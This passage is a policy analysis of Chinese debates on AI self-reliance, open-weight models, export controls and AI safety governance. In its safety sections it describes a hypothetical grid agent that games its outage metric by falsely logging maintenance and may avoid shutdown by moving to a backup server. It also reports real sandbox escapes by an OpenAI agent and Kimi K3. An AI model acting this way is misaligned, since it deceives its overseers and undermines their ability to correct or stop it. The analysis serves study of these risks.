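Cai Cuihong thinks even that outcome requires China to make progress in frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and its position in the global ecosystem, all at the same time. If China responds only with "duplicative construction or low-grade substitution", the pressure may entrench the gap. For example, several local governments could pay for near-identical projects, leaving less money for research that none of them would fund alone. Companies that have to use a weaker domestic product could also fall behind foreign competitors that use the better one.

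Earlier cases show both outcomes. The effect of the Huawei ban on SMIC fits her medium-term stage, while replacing imported steel balls for ballpoint pens succeeded technically but achieved little. Her condition is hard to test in advance, though. Once the outcome is known, anyone can attribute a success to real capability and a failure to low-grade substitution. To guide spending, officials would need to tell the two apart while a project is under way, for example by checking whether customers buy the product when they are free to choose another.

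Cai Cuihong gives mixed evidence on how Chinese AI now compares with American AI. She cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as proof that chip restrictions have not kept Chinese models from approaching the frontier. She adds that Moonshot concedes in the model's technical report that Kimi K3 trails the best closed American models. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, by a Stanford count that leaves out Chinese government funds. She calls advanced chips, along with the memory, packaging and software that go with them, China's most conspicuous bottleneck.

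She does not count on American goodwill either. *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye, 2025) describes American technology policy in terms borrowed from war, as a mixture of attrition, denial, punishment and risk. She argues for openness because she thinks the contest has changed. In the Guancha.cn interview, she says Washington no longer aims only to restrict what China can obtain, and under the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. China could make all its own chips and still lose that contest if nobody abroad used its models. She thinks Washington's greatest fear is that more restrictions will turn China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a contest over a global open-source ecosystem.

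### Open weights as a way round the blockade

The best-known example of this idea is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. Liu and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek重构AI产业链“韧性生态”*, describe R1 as a way out of what they call the "long-plank fence". The planks are the technologies in which the United States is strongest, which Washington builds into a fence through export controls, technical standards and alliances.

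In their account, DeepSeek first reduced its need for what the United States withheld. Its models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Another technique cuts by about 93 percent the memory the model needs to keep track of text it has already read. DeepSeek also trained with less precise numbers, which take less computing, and kept the resulting loss of accuracy within 0.25 percent. These savings let it charge 16 yuan for a million tokens (fragments of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged 438 yuan for its comparable model, o1.

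DeepSeek then gave the model away under a permissive licence. Between 30 January and 6 February 2025, ten cloud providers began offering DeepSeek's models or the tools to run them. The providers included Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei, which ran the models on its own Ascend chips. Liu and Li note that the model could keep spreading through shared code even where authorities blocked DeepSeek's service.

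Open release also helps a company that is short of chips. Training a model and answering millions of users a day both take a great deal of computing power, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese developers with limited chips find it hard to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. When foreign companies download a model and run it on their own machines, they supply the computing power themselves, in some cases with Nvidia chips that the Chinese developer could not have bought.

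Openness gets Chinese developers around only part of the blockade. It brings them users, attention and outside improvements to their models, but no chips for the next round of training. Liu and Li were premature in claiming, within weeks of R1's release, that America's dominance of AI was already breaking up.

Their recommendations also favour openness less consistently than their praise of DeepSeek suggests. They begin with a national effort on core technologies and a regularly updated list of bottlenecks, which any supporter of the control view could endorse. They then ask for a national open-source strategy, with Chinese licences and credit for open-source work when researchers are evaluated. They also want leading companies to export Chinese standards and attach certification to them, to achieve "ecosystem lock-in". Foreign users would then find it hard to leave, as Chinese writers say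 China does with Nvidia's software.

### AI and the Cold War

Su and Jia, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, defend openness by criticising two historical comparisons. Many Western and Chinese writers compare AI to nuclear weapons and the US–China contest to the Cold War. Su and Jia think both comparisons encourage governments to keep secrets and form blocs.

A nuclear weapon needs scarce materials, such as uranium or plutonium, and large facilities that outsiders can watch. It has few uses, and governments know what they are trying to prevent even when they don't know who has the material. AI development depends much more on shared research, and most of AI's value comes from uses that nobody can list in advance. Neither regulators nor developers can fully foresee the risks, which Su and Jia call "shared ignorance". If governments classified AI research as they classified nuclear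 research, they would slow AI's spread and still not know which dangers to guard against.

Su and Jia argue that the Cold War comparison fails for a different reason. The American and Soviet blocs traded very little with each other, so neither side lost much by keeping the other out. China and the United States depend heavily on each other in trade, science and supply chains, and other countries have far more influence than a two-bloc picture implies. Su and Jia cite the American plan of January 2025, which would sort countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips, as a product of Cold War thinking. They say DeepSeek does not necessarily mean that China has broken through the blockade, but they think the open release of its model is enough to show that a blockade cannot work.

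That last step goes too far, because not all of AI spreads like software. For export control, advanced chips are more like nuclear material than software, since few factories can make them and governments can stop them at a border. Cai Cuihong makes a more careful distinction, saying that the capabilities of large models spread easily while chips and computing power remain scarce. An argument for openness based on how easily AI spreads is therefore strong for models but weak for hardware.

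Mutual dependence also failed to prevent the restrictions. Washington could threaten ZTE with ruin in 2018 because the two economies were closely linked. Economic ties restrain a government only if breaking them would hurt its own country enough to matter. If Wang Jisi's team was right that China would lose more from a separation, mutual dependence protected the United States better than it protected China.

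### Keeping something to withhold

China can respond to this imbalance by making others more dependent on it. Under the openness view, it keeps supplying them, and foreign governments avoid breaking ties because that would hurt their own companies. Counter-pressure instead means threatening to cut off supply. Chinese writers often discuss the two approaches together, but such threats give customers a reason to find other suppliers.

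Rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, are the clearest case. Cai Cuihong counts China's strength in rare earths and in processing other critical minerals as a possible constraint on the American AI supply chain. Washington's pause in additions to the Entity List showed that the constraint is real. But Liu and Li report that the United States has also worked with Australia and Canada to build another source of supply. American officials had concluded that they should depend less on China, much as Chinese officials decided after the ban on ZTE that they should depend less on the United States.

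Open-weight models make a poor weapon of this kind, because Beijing cannot take back copies that foreigners have downloaded. Losing access to later versions could still hurt those users. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that start-ups and research institutions around the world have turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. She thinks a cut-off could damage them even more than it would damage the Chinese AI industry.

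Foreign governments can also end their countries' dependence on Chinese models. According to Cai Cuihong, officials in Washington have discussed putting Chinese model developers on the Entity List and restricting American firms from hosting their models. She thinks the government could effectively ban the models without announcing a ban, through procurement rules, legal liability and security warnings. The popularity of Chinese models in the United States may therefore provoke restrictions as well as discourage them.

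Cai Cuihong recommends that China present itself to countries such as France and Japan as one option among several, rather than replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on China. That offer would attract buyers, but they would believe it less if China had recently used its exports as a threat.

### Releases that nobody can recall

The main drawback of open weights is that the developer cannot withdraw them, which is also why they reassure foreign users. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block an abusive customer, repair a fault or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no such control over their copies. A user can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and use it to write malicious software.

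Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights but has not, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk from recent models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to organise on, and the most capable models can require millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so, but that the risk had not reached that point by August 2026. He cites a joint American and British government assessment that found the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models lagging significantly.

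Both sides could find support in Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi called for "open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. But Webster notes that Chinese planners were already using that phrase in 2017, before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was security and controllability. Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them.

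Others expected the balance to shift soon. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that analysts thought regulation might soon change, because Chinese models were quickly closing the gap with the frontier. On 1 October, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

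Two weeks later, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that partly confirm the prediction. The draft adds 40 technologies to the national catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies would be barred from exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, or of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other important models would be restricted, but companies could still export them if they followed the rules. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the leading models as a main target.

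The ministries left considerable room for openness. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the export controls, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry cited misuse as one reason for the controls, mentioning systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. It invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register certain transfers in the meantime.

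The draft therefore does not cover existing open models, but it may cover future ones. A model is not public until its developer releases it, and simplified licensing suggests that releasing its weights could require a licence. The ministry would then have a procedure for stopping releases, similar to the "tiered openness" that Cai Cuihong had recommended in August, with different rules for different technologies.

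The draft treats rented access more leniently than downloads. AsiaOne reports that the draft would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, where the model stays on computers the supplier runs. The distinction makes sense as a precaution against misuse, because the supplier keeps control of the model. Rented access would also give Beijing a means of counter-pressure that open weights do not, since a supplier can cut off a foreign customer. The ZTE ban gave Chinese companies reason to worry about American suppliers, and foreign companies will have the same reason to worry about Chinese ones if the final rules move China's best models from downloads to rented access.

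## The case for putting the safety of AI systems first

A Chinese model may give dangerous answers or do things its users never asked for, whether foreign customers rent it or download it. Some Chinese scientists and legal scholars think such behaviour matters more than who supplies the technology. In their view, a system built wholly from Chinese parts can still fail in unfamiliar conditions or escape its operators' control.

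Few of these authors oppose self-reliance. They mostly write about a different danger and rarely mention the foreign origin of chips or software.

### A power grid with the wrong goal

A country can own an AI system and still be harmed by it. Suppose a provincial grid company lets an AI agent, a system that acts on its own instead of only answering questions, decide which power lines to run and when to disconnect them. The setting is realistic, since Zhang Yaqin wrote in 2024 that large models were entering power grids and power stations. Zhang, a Tsinghua engineer, has also proposed setting aside 10 percent of AI funding for work on risk. In this example, Huawei supplies the chips and the framework, and another Chinese company supplies the model, so no foreign government can interrupt any of it.

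The company wants reliable electricity for everyone, but it has to give the agent a measurable goal, so it tells the agent to minimise the household-minutes lost to unplanned outages. Planned maintenance doesn't count, because it is supposed to be rare and useful.

One cold evening, an overloaded line serving 100,000 homes has a one-in-ten chance of failing for four hours. If the agent leaves it on, the average loss is 2.4 million household-minutes (a tenth of 240 minutes, times 100,000 homes). If it disconnects the district for four hours and records this as maintenance, the homes lose 24 million household-minutes, but none of this loss counts towards its score. The agent therefore disconnects the district and gets a perfect score, while residents lose ten times as much supply as they would have lost on average with the line left on.

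The chips calculated correctly, and the model found the best solution to the problem Chinese engineers set. But managers may learn that something is wrong only when residents complain, because their own figures show an excellent month.

Switching the agent off could be harder than it sounds. A pause would return control to slower human operators and bring back the risk of unplanned outages, so an agent that plans several steps ahead would score better by avoiding it, perhaps by moving its work to a backup server. The agent would not need consciousness or ill will, but it would need considerable skill and access to its own controls. This part of the example is therefore more speculative than the false maintenance.

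| What the grid company needs | What a fully Chinese system gives it |
|---|---|
| Supply | Foreign governments cannot stop deliveries or updates |
| Repair | Chinese engineers can change and retrain the model without foreign permission |
| Inspection | Engineers can open every file, but cannot reliably read the model's reasons from its parameters |
| Correct goals | No help: the company could have given a foreign model the same goal |
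| Predictable behaviour | No help: this depends on training, and on tests in conditions like that cold evening |
| Reliable shutdown | No help: this depends on a switch that the agent cannot reach or work around |

Self-reliance is most useful for correcting a fault that somebody has already found. Finding or avoiding faults takes a different kind of work.

### How often the fault lies in the model

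Real cases also suggest that many failures have little to do with the supplier. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, drawn from incident databases, technical reports and research papers. In 255 of them, the problem arose from the model's own workings without hostile interference, while the other 268 involved deliberate attacks or misuse.

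The first group includes false statements, bias, leaks of private information and answers on subjects beyond the model's competence. The attacks include prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, inputs altered to confuse it, theft of information and contamination of its training data. Jia and colleagues prescribe supply-chain checks only for contaminated training data. An attacker who plants harmful examples there can leave a fault in the finished model that ordinary tests rarely detect. For critical infrastructure, they want reviewers to check where a model, its data and its software components came from. The control view is strongest here, although a criminal inside China could also contaminate training data.

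The nearly even split depends on which cases people reported or studied, so model faults and attacks may not be equally common in practice. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, filled in a standard record for each case. Human experts reviewed only the records on which the models disagreed, so they could have missed mistakes that all six models made.

To rank risks, Jia and colleagues give each one five scores from 1 to 9 and combine them as follows:

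- Severity = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × users affected
- Likelihood = 0.4 × ease of reproducing + 0.4 × ease of triggering + 0.2 × ease of discovery

They apply this to a study in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot about 50 common medicines. Only 54 percent of its 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 percent could lead to serious harm or death. The case scores 9 for severity and 7.2 for likelihood, which makes it a high risk.

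The likelihood formula suits attacks better than faults in the model. An attacker is more likely to use a weakness that is easy to find, so ease of discovery should raise the score. But a fault that arises without an attacker is often worse when nobody notices it. Under this formula, the grid agent's false maintenance would count as less likely because it is well hidden.

Jia and colleagues leave catastrophes out of their ranking and recommend that specialists assess them separately, reasoning that language models still operate in controlled settings and behave within foreseeable limits. That assumption soon looked weaker. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

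### Planning for an AI Chernobyl

*From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) is mainly about how China could prevent an AI accident comparable to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, thinks ordinary risk management pays too little attention to what causes a danger and to the harm that continues after an accident. AI adds the problem of speed. If a self-driving car identifies a pedestrian, calculates a path and brakes within a tenth of a second, nobody has time to correct a faulty sensor reading.

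Weng's plan has three requirements: transparency, prevention and interruption. For transparency, he wants independent auditors to be able to trace how a system reached a decision, without the company having to publish its source code. He also wants systems to explain their decisions to users, and records to track each piece of data from collection to deletion. Prevention covers most of his emergency measures. "Interruption" means stopping harm from passing to later generations through energy use, lasting ethical damage or the loss of human skills, though English readers could easily take it to mean switching off a machine.

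His emergency measures include a physical cut-off that works independently of the AI, like the relay that trips an overloaded circuit. He also wants important systems to keep a simple offline version that can maintain water and electricity supplies. With both, if a grid agent avoided a pause, managers could disconnect it and still supply the homes. But these measures would not reveal the false maintenance, because an auditor would have to ask why the agent had disconnected the district to discover that.

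Other proposals are much harder to carry out. Weng wants an ethics module that no AI can bypass and continuous monitoring of a model's underlying reasoning, but nobody yet knows how to build either reliably. Models that can write code by themselves would face monthly audits, and almost every leading model can now do this. If one region detected an extreme danger, authorities could freeze parts of similar systems worldwide, which would require rival governments to trust one another's warnings. Weng also wants planners to treat the worst case as certain. This keeps them from dismissing unlikely disasters, but it gives them no way to decide which disaster should get money first.

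In his article, Weng mentions foreign technology only when reviewing earlier research, where he cites a legal scholar's worries about ChatGPT processing Chinese data. His safeguards would apply equally to Chinese and foreign systems.

### An early warning about general intelligence

Chinese researchers wrote about more extreme dangers before ChatGPT existed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, considered machines that could do every kind of intellectual task. The seven authors, who include the senior computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, wrote the paper for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI security and self-reliance. They complained that Chinese universities and companies focused on developing AI and paid little attention to the safety of general intelligence.

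They identified three sources of danger. The first was that people could not explain the models. A doctor who did not know which symptoms had led a machine to its diagnosis could judge its reliability only from statistics. The second was unreliable algorithms and hardware. They cited a European rocket launch that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. The third was uncontrollable autonomy. A machine that designed its own successors could improve faster than people could follow, and might stop obeying people once it was strong enough.

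Liu and colleagues compared the human and the machine to an employer and an employee whose interests may differ. A machine that can choose its own strategy could behave well in early tests and badly later, so good test results would not prove it was safe.

For the research stage, they proposed mathematical work on explaining models, explicit limits on each action a machine could take, and an outside monitor that could interrupt the machine. They also wanted common technical standards, and gave Nvidia's CUDA software as an example of how standard components speed up computing. They did not discuss China's dependence on that software, although their project was partly about self-reliance.

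For machines in use, they reviewed four ways to shape a system's motives, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

- State rules or desired outcomes directly.
- Train the system to limit its own ambitions.
- Start with a well-motivated agent and increase its abilities.
- Give the system a procedure for working out its own standards.

They found problems with several of these. An AI told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The grid agent similarly meets its stated goal but defeats the purpose behind it. Increasing a well-motivated agent's abilities could also change its motives.

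The paper is now mainly of historical interest. It predicted that general intelligence would come from computers modelled closely on the brain, and it gave a large place to machine consciousness. Later Chinese work tests existing language models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a set of evaluations for which Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a further set of tests, produced at several Beijing institutions. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), from Fudan University, discusses machines more capable than people. Concordia AI also worked with the developer Z.AI on managing the risks of open-weight models, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues published the result in November as *Frontier Open-Weight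 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Official documents also took up the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern from the 2024 safety framework, which mentioned future systems that might copy themselves and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users were to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

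In November 2026, an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the article did not call for slower development.

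### Zeng Yi's reasons for delay

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants AI development to slow down. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told Shen (沈, 2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, that companies were rushing into large models while few people discussed how to prevent harm. He did not think six months would be enough time to prepare, but he preferred it to no preparation.

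Zeng made a broader case in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator for the *People's Daily*. China Daily published excerpts on 13 February as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng defined superintelligence as a system that surpasses people in every respect, and argued that safety must come first in developing it. Even a small difference between its goals and human values could be catastrophic, because such a capable system would pursue the wrong goal so effectively. Developers should therefore not weaken safeguards merely because they fear the safeguards will reduce a model's abilities.

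Zeng also thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably fail for superintelligence. Developers now use this technique, among other methods, to teach models acceptable behaviour. People rate a model's answers, and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng considers familiar problems such as privacy leaks manageable through repeated rounds of attack, defence and testing, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave no chance of another round. He would rather wait, because society would lose some benefits for a time if the danger proved smaller than expected, whereas the loss from hurrying may be permanent if the danger is real.

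The argument does not depend on Zeng's belief that superintelligence would be conscious, since a wrong goal and great ability are enough to cause the harm. His preferred solution is for such a system to develop empathy and altruism by itself, which he hopes is possible, instead of just following rules. This is less convincing, because people who could not understand the system's thinking would also struggle to tell real altruism from a good imitation.

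Delay also poses a problem if other countries continue development. Zeng points out that one country could perhaps build superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require cooperation. He wants an international institution to coordinate this, and thinks the most advanced countries bear the greatest responsibility. Such an institution would help only if the United States and China both accepted its limits.

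Some Chinese scientists are also concerned about keeping control of AI but do not focus on superintelligence. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering argued that large models mainly calculate the most probable output and lack genuine perception. The risk he describes comes from giving practical tasks to systems that understand too little.

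### Catching up to "feel the risks"

Supporters of the control view can answer that a country far behind cannot test the most advanced systems or influence the rules for them. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made a similar point in remarks that Thorbecke cites from Reuters. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

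Chinese models have already shown one of these dangers. During a cybersecurity test in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Thorbecke credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American company, while The Straits Times says the sandbox belonged to the British government's AI Security Institute. On either account, foreign testing exposed the behaviour, and Chinese ownership of the model did not ensure that Chinese testers would find it first. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also warns that agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way.

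The answer is stronger for closed foreign models. On 13 September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Chinese testers cannot open these models, but capable Chinese models would help the country learn what attackers might do and prepare defences. Hugging Face found Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 more useful for investigating the July break-in than American models with tighter restrictions, but it did not have to own GLM-5.2 or make the chips it ran on.

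Technical strength probably also helps a country negotiate international rules. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A country that only bought AI from others would have little to offer in such talks. But China can regulate AI at home without leading the world in the technology. It issued its rules for agents while its best models still trailed the best American ones.

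The argument about falling behind is therefore a good reason for China to keep advanced models, enough computing power to run them, and skilled testers, but not to postpone safety work until it catches up. Building a system comparable to Mythos could let Chinese researchers learn about dangers that they cannot study from outside. But it would also create another system whose goals they had to specify correctly and which they had to be able to shut down reliably. They should ideally do both before giving the system access to a power grid.

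## The case for treating dependence and unsafe behaviour as one task

Chinese officials rarely acknowledge a trade-off between catching up and staying safe. Their standard formula is to give equal weight to development and security (发展与安全并重). In this view, falling behind and losing control are both dangers that a single policy must address.

Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, explains the idea to foreign readers in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025). Yao writes that risks could get out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, but that bad governance could stifle innovation. China's answer is "two hands, both strong", an old party slogan about pursuing two aims with equal energy. Yao wants developers to consider security from the first stage of research, regulators to treat different uses differently, and operators to monitor their systems and prepare for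 emergencies.

The formula of balancing development and security does not neatly match the dangers of dependence and unsafe behaviour, because security (*anquan*) covers supply as well as behaviour. A domestic AI chip counts as development, since it supports an industry, and as security, since no foreign state can withhold it. A test of whether a model resists being switched off counts only as security. An official could therefore claim to have balanced development and security by paying for chips alone.

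### Measures that help with both dangers

The best argument for a single policy is that a cut-off and a malfunction can leave people in the same position. A hospital that loses its diagnostic model needs another way to treat patients, whether the supplier withdrew the model or doctors found that it gave wrong answers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) advises government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive users to be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The same preparation would also help them during an embargo.

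Using several suppliers also helps with both dependence and unsafe behaviour. The framework recommends more diverse sources for the AI supply chain, and separately warns that a flaw in a foundation model passes to the models that developers build on it. If ten hospitals use the same model, one export ban or one hidden flaw could affect all ten. But buying from ten companies would not help much if all ten had adapted the same open-weight model.

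The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, describes a more direct link in its *AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025)*, published in January 2026. A company that builds a service on someone else's model often knows little about the model's data, framework or parameters. It can add filters or a checked knowledge base, but it cannot effectively prevent faults that arise inside the model. Dependence on a supplier therefore makes unsafe behaviour harder to correct, even when the supplier is Chinese.

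Other measures reduce one danger and increase the other. CAICT recommends that organisations in finance, medicine and education run models on their own premises where possible. This keeps their data in-house and prevents a supplier from switching the model off remotely. But CAICT also reports that Ollama, a program for running models such as DeepSeek's locally, left a network port open by default without checking who was connecting. Outsiders could use the port to steal information or feed the system false information. An organisation that runs its own model must also protect it, and a small hospital may do this less well than a large supplier would.

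### One project, separate papers

The title of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project, "New Generation AI Security and Independent, Controllable Development", covered both dangers. In 2021 the academy's journal published several of the project's papers in one issue, including the paper on artificial general intelligence, one on ethics, and one on core hardware and software.

Gao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that Chinese companies designed chips almost as well as the world's leaders but relied heavily on foreign design tools. Chinese chip manufacturing was two generations behind, and most companies still used foreign open-source frameworks and algorithms. Gao and colleagues considered it urgent to end this dependence, and set goals for two dates:

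- **By 2025**, China should achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies and produce a series of landmark products. It should have a competitive advantage in several important fields and lead the world in some technologies and applications.
- **By 2035**, it should have a more complete system for developing AI hardware and software independently. It should lead the world overall in theory, technology and applications, and be one of the main centres of AI innovation.

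Neither goal includes a number, so it is hard to say whether China met the first one. DeepSeek's R1 could reasonably count as a landmark product, but its success would not show that China had made a breakthrough in chips. Gao and colleagues also wanted Chinese suppliers to meet all of China's demand for AI hardware, a more demanding aim for which they set no date. They called for research on the light sources, lenses and alignment systems inside advanced lithography machines, and on new kinds of chips that imitate the brain or compute with light. They also proposed open-source software platforms under Chinese control, to avoid the risks of relying on foreign ones.

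The paper on dependence contains almost nothing about how AI systems behave. It mentions security protection for intelligent systems once, in a list of tasks for making hardware and software work together. The paper on general intelligence does not cover dependence. The project thus dealt with both dangers by giving them to different teams, and neither paper covers how to divide money or attention between the two dangers.

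Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) come closer to weighing one aim against another in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*. They criticise companies for putting technology first and overlooking ethical risks. They call the research stage the first line of defence, since developers can still remove basic faults in a program before anyone uses it. But they warn that overly strict laws could discourage start-ups and small companies.

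Their compromise is the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out new products under supervision and face simpler rules for entering the market. They expect sandboxes to help Chinese industry gain a first-mover advantage, but would admit a product only if its risks are under control. This puts safety ahead of speed, but the rule is hard to apply to the most capable systems. The general-intelligence paper, which Gao Wen also co-wrote, warned that a machine could behave well in tests and badly later, so supervisors might admit an unsafe one by mistake.

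### What the legislature heard

In April 2024, Sun Ninghui, a computer scientist and member of the engineering academy, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In the translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Sun's list of security risks is longer than his list of China's difficulties in computing.

Most of the risks Sun listed concern false content. They include forged videos of political leaders, 277 websites that spread fake news, and a fraud that used an imitated voice to take $35 million from a Hong Kong company. Sun also warned that large models make factual errors, lean towards Western values, can be manipulated and leak sensitive data. The list does not include AI systems that escape human control. One item combines dependence with unsafe behaviour. Sun said that ChatGPT adds its users' input to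 its training data, and that this gives the United States access to non-public Chinese information.

Sun then described four difficulties in computing:

- The United States leads in talent, basic algorithms, models, training data and computing power, and Sun expected the gap to last.
- American restrictions block the best chips and limit Chinese manufacturing, which leaves domestic chips two to three generations behind.
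- Few developers use Chinese frameworks, and Chinese companies have not combined their products into one competitive system.
- Adapting AI to industries outside the internet sector costs a great deal, partly because each one needs so much customisation.

For the risks, Sun asked for technology to detect false information and monitor large models, and for models that people can trust. Sun also urged the legislature to speed up an AI law with rules on disclosure, audits and liability. For development, Sun presented three strategic choices: whether to build a closed, unified technology system or an open-source one, whether to concentrate on models or on new infrastructure, and whether to use AI mainly to support the virtual economy or the real one. Lawmakers could themselves act on the remedies for the risks, but the choices about development were mostly for ministries and companies to make.

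Geopolitechs observed that the legislature was moving cautiously on an AI law, mainly because the government's top priorities were reviving the economy and restoring entrepreneurs' confidence. Nearly two years later, CAICT's survey of Chinese regulation listed rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but no general AI law. If Geopolitechs was right about the motive, the legislature chose between the two aims and put growth first.

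### Where each danger stands in the Governance Framework

The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists 26 risks. Thirteen are "inherent" in the technology, and the last of these is the disruption of supplies by foreign governments. The other thirteen come from how people use AI, and the last of them is that AI may escape human control. TC260 did not rank the risks, so the measures it proposed are a better guide than the order of the list to which of these two it considered more serious.

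| | Disrupted supply | AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| How the framework classifies it | A risk from AI systems | An ethical risk |
| Technical measure | Consider supply-chain security when choosing chips, software, tools and data; find and repair flaws | Equip AI in key sectors with effective emergency controls |
| Governance measure | Share technology as open source, develop chips and frameworks jointly, and find more varied suppliers | No separate measure; general ones apply, such as grading systems by risk and training safety specialists |

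The governance measure for supply is closer to the openness view than to the control view. The English text does not use the phrase "independent and controllable", perhaps because TC260 wrote it partly for foreign governments and companies. The technical measure deals mostly with flawed products and would do little to help a company that could not buy the products it needed.

The measure against uncontrollable AI has a different gap. Emergency controls at a power station could stop a faulty agent there but might not reach a system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

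The second version, from September 2025, pays more attention to this danger. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. The appendix states that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily reported that Wang called this change a "major leap".

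Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* shows that the second version still includes open-source and supply-chain security among its governance measures. The main changes, however, are in other areas. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that TC260 added a third category for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, including lost jobs, harm to education, and pressure on energy and resources. TC260 also rewrote its guidelines to cover every stage of an AI system's life.

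The most useful addition for settling conflicts is a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. An assessor grades a risk by how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. A regulator could use the grade to decide when safety should come before speed, but only if each level has a fixed consequence. For example, the scale would settle many disputes if "extremely serious" meant that nobody could release the system, but not if it meant only that the developer should take more care.

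Open-source models show why it matters to treat dependence and unsafe behaviour as one task. The first version recommended open-source sharing as a protection against supply disruptions. In the second, the drafters warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only technical remedy they proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Suppose an assessor discovers a serious flaw in a Chinese open-weight model that many companies have adopted to avoid American technology. The assessor would understand the flaw better but still not know whether to tell those companies to stop using the model.

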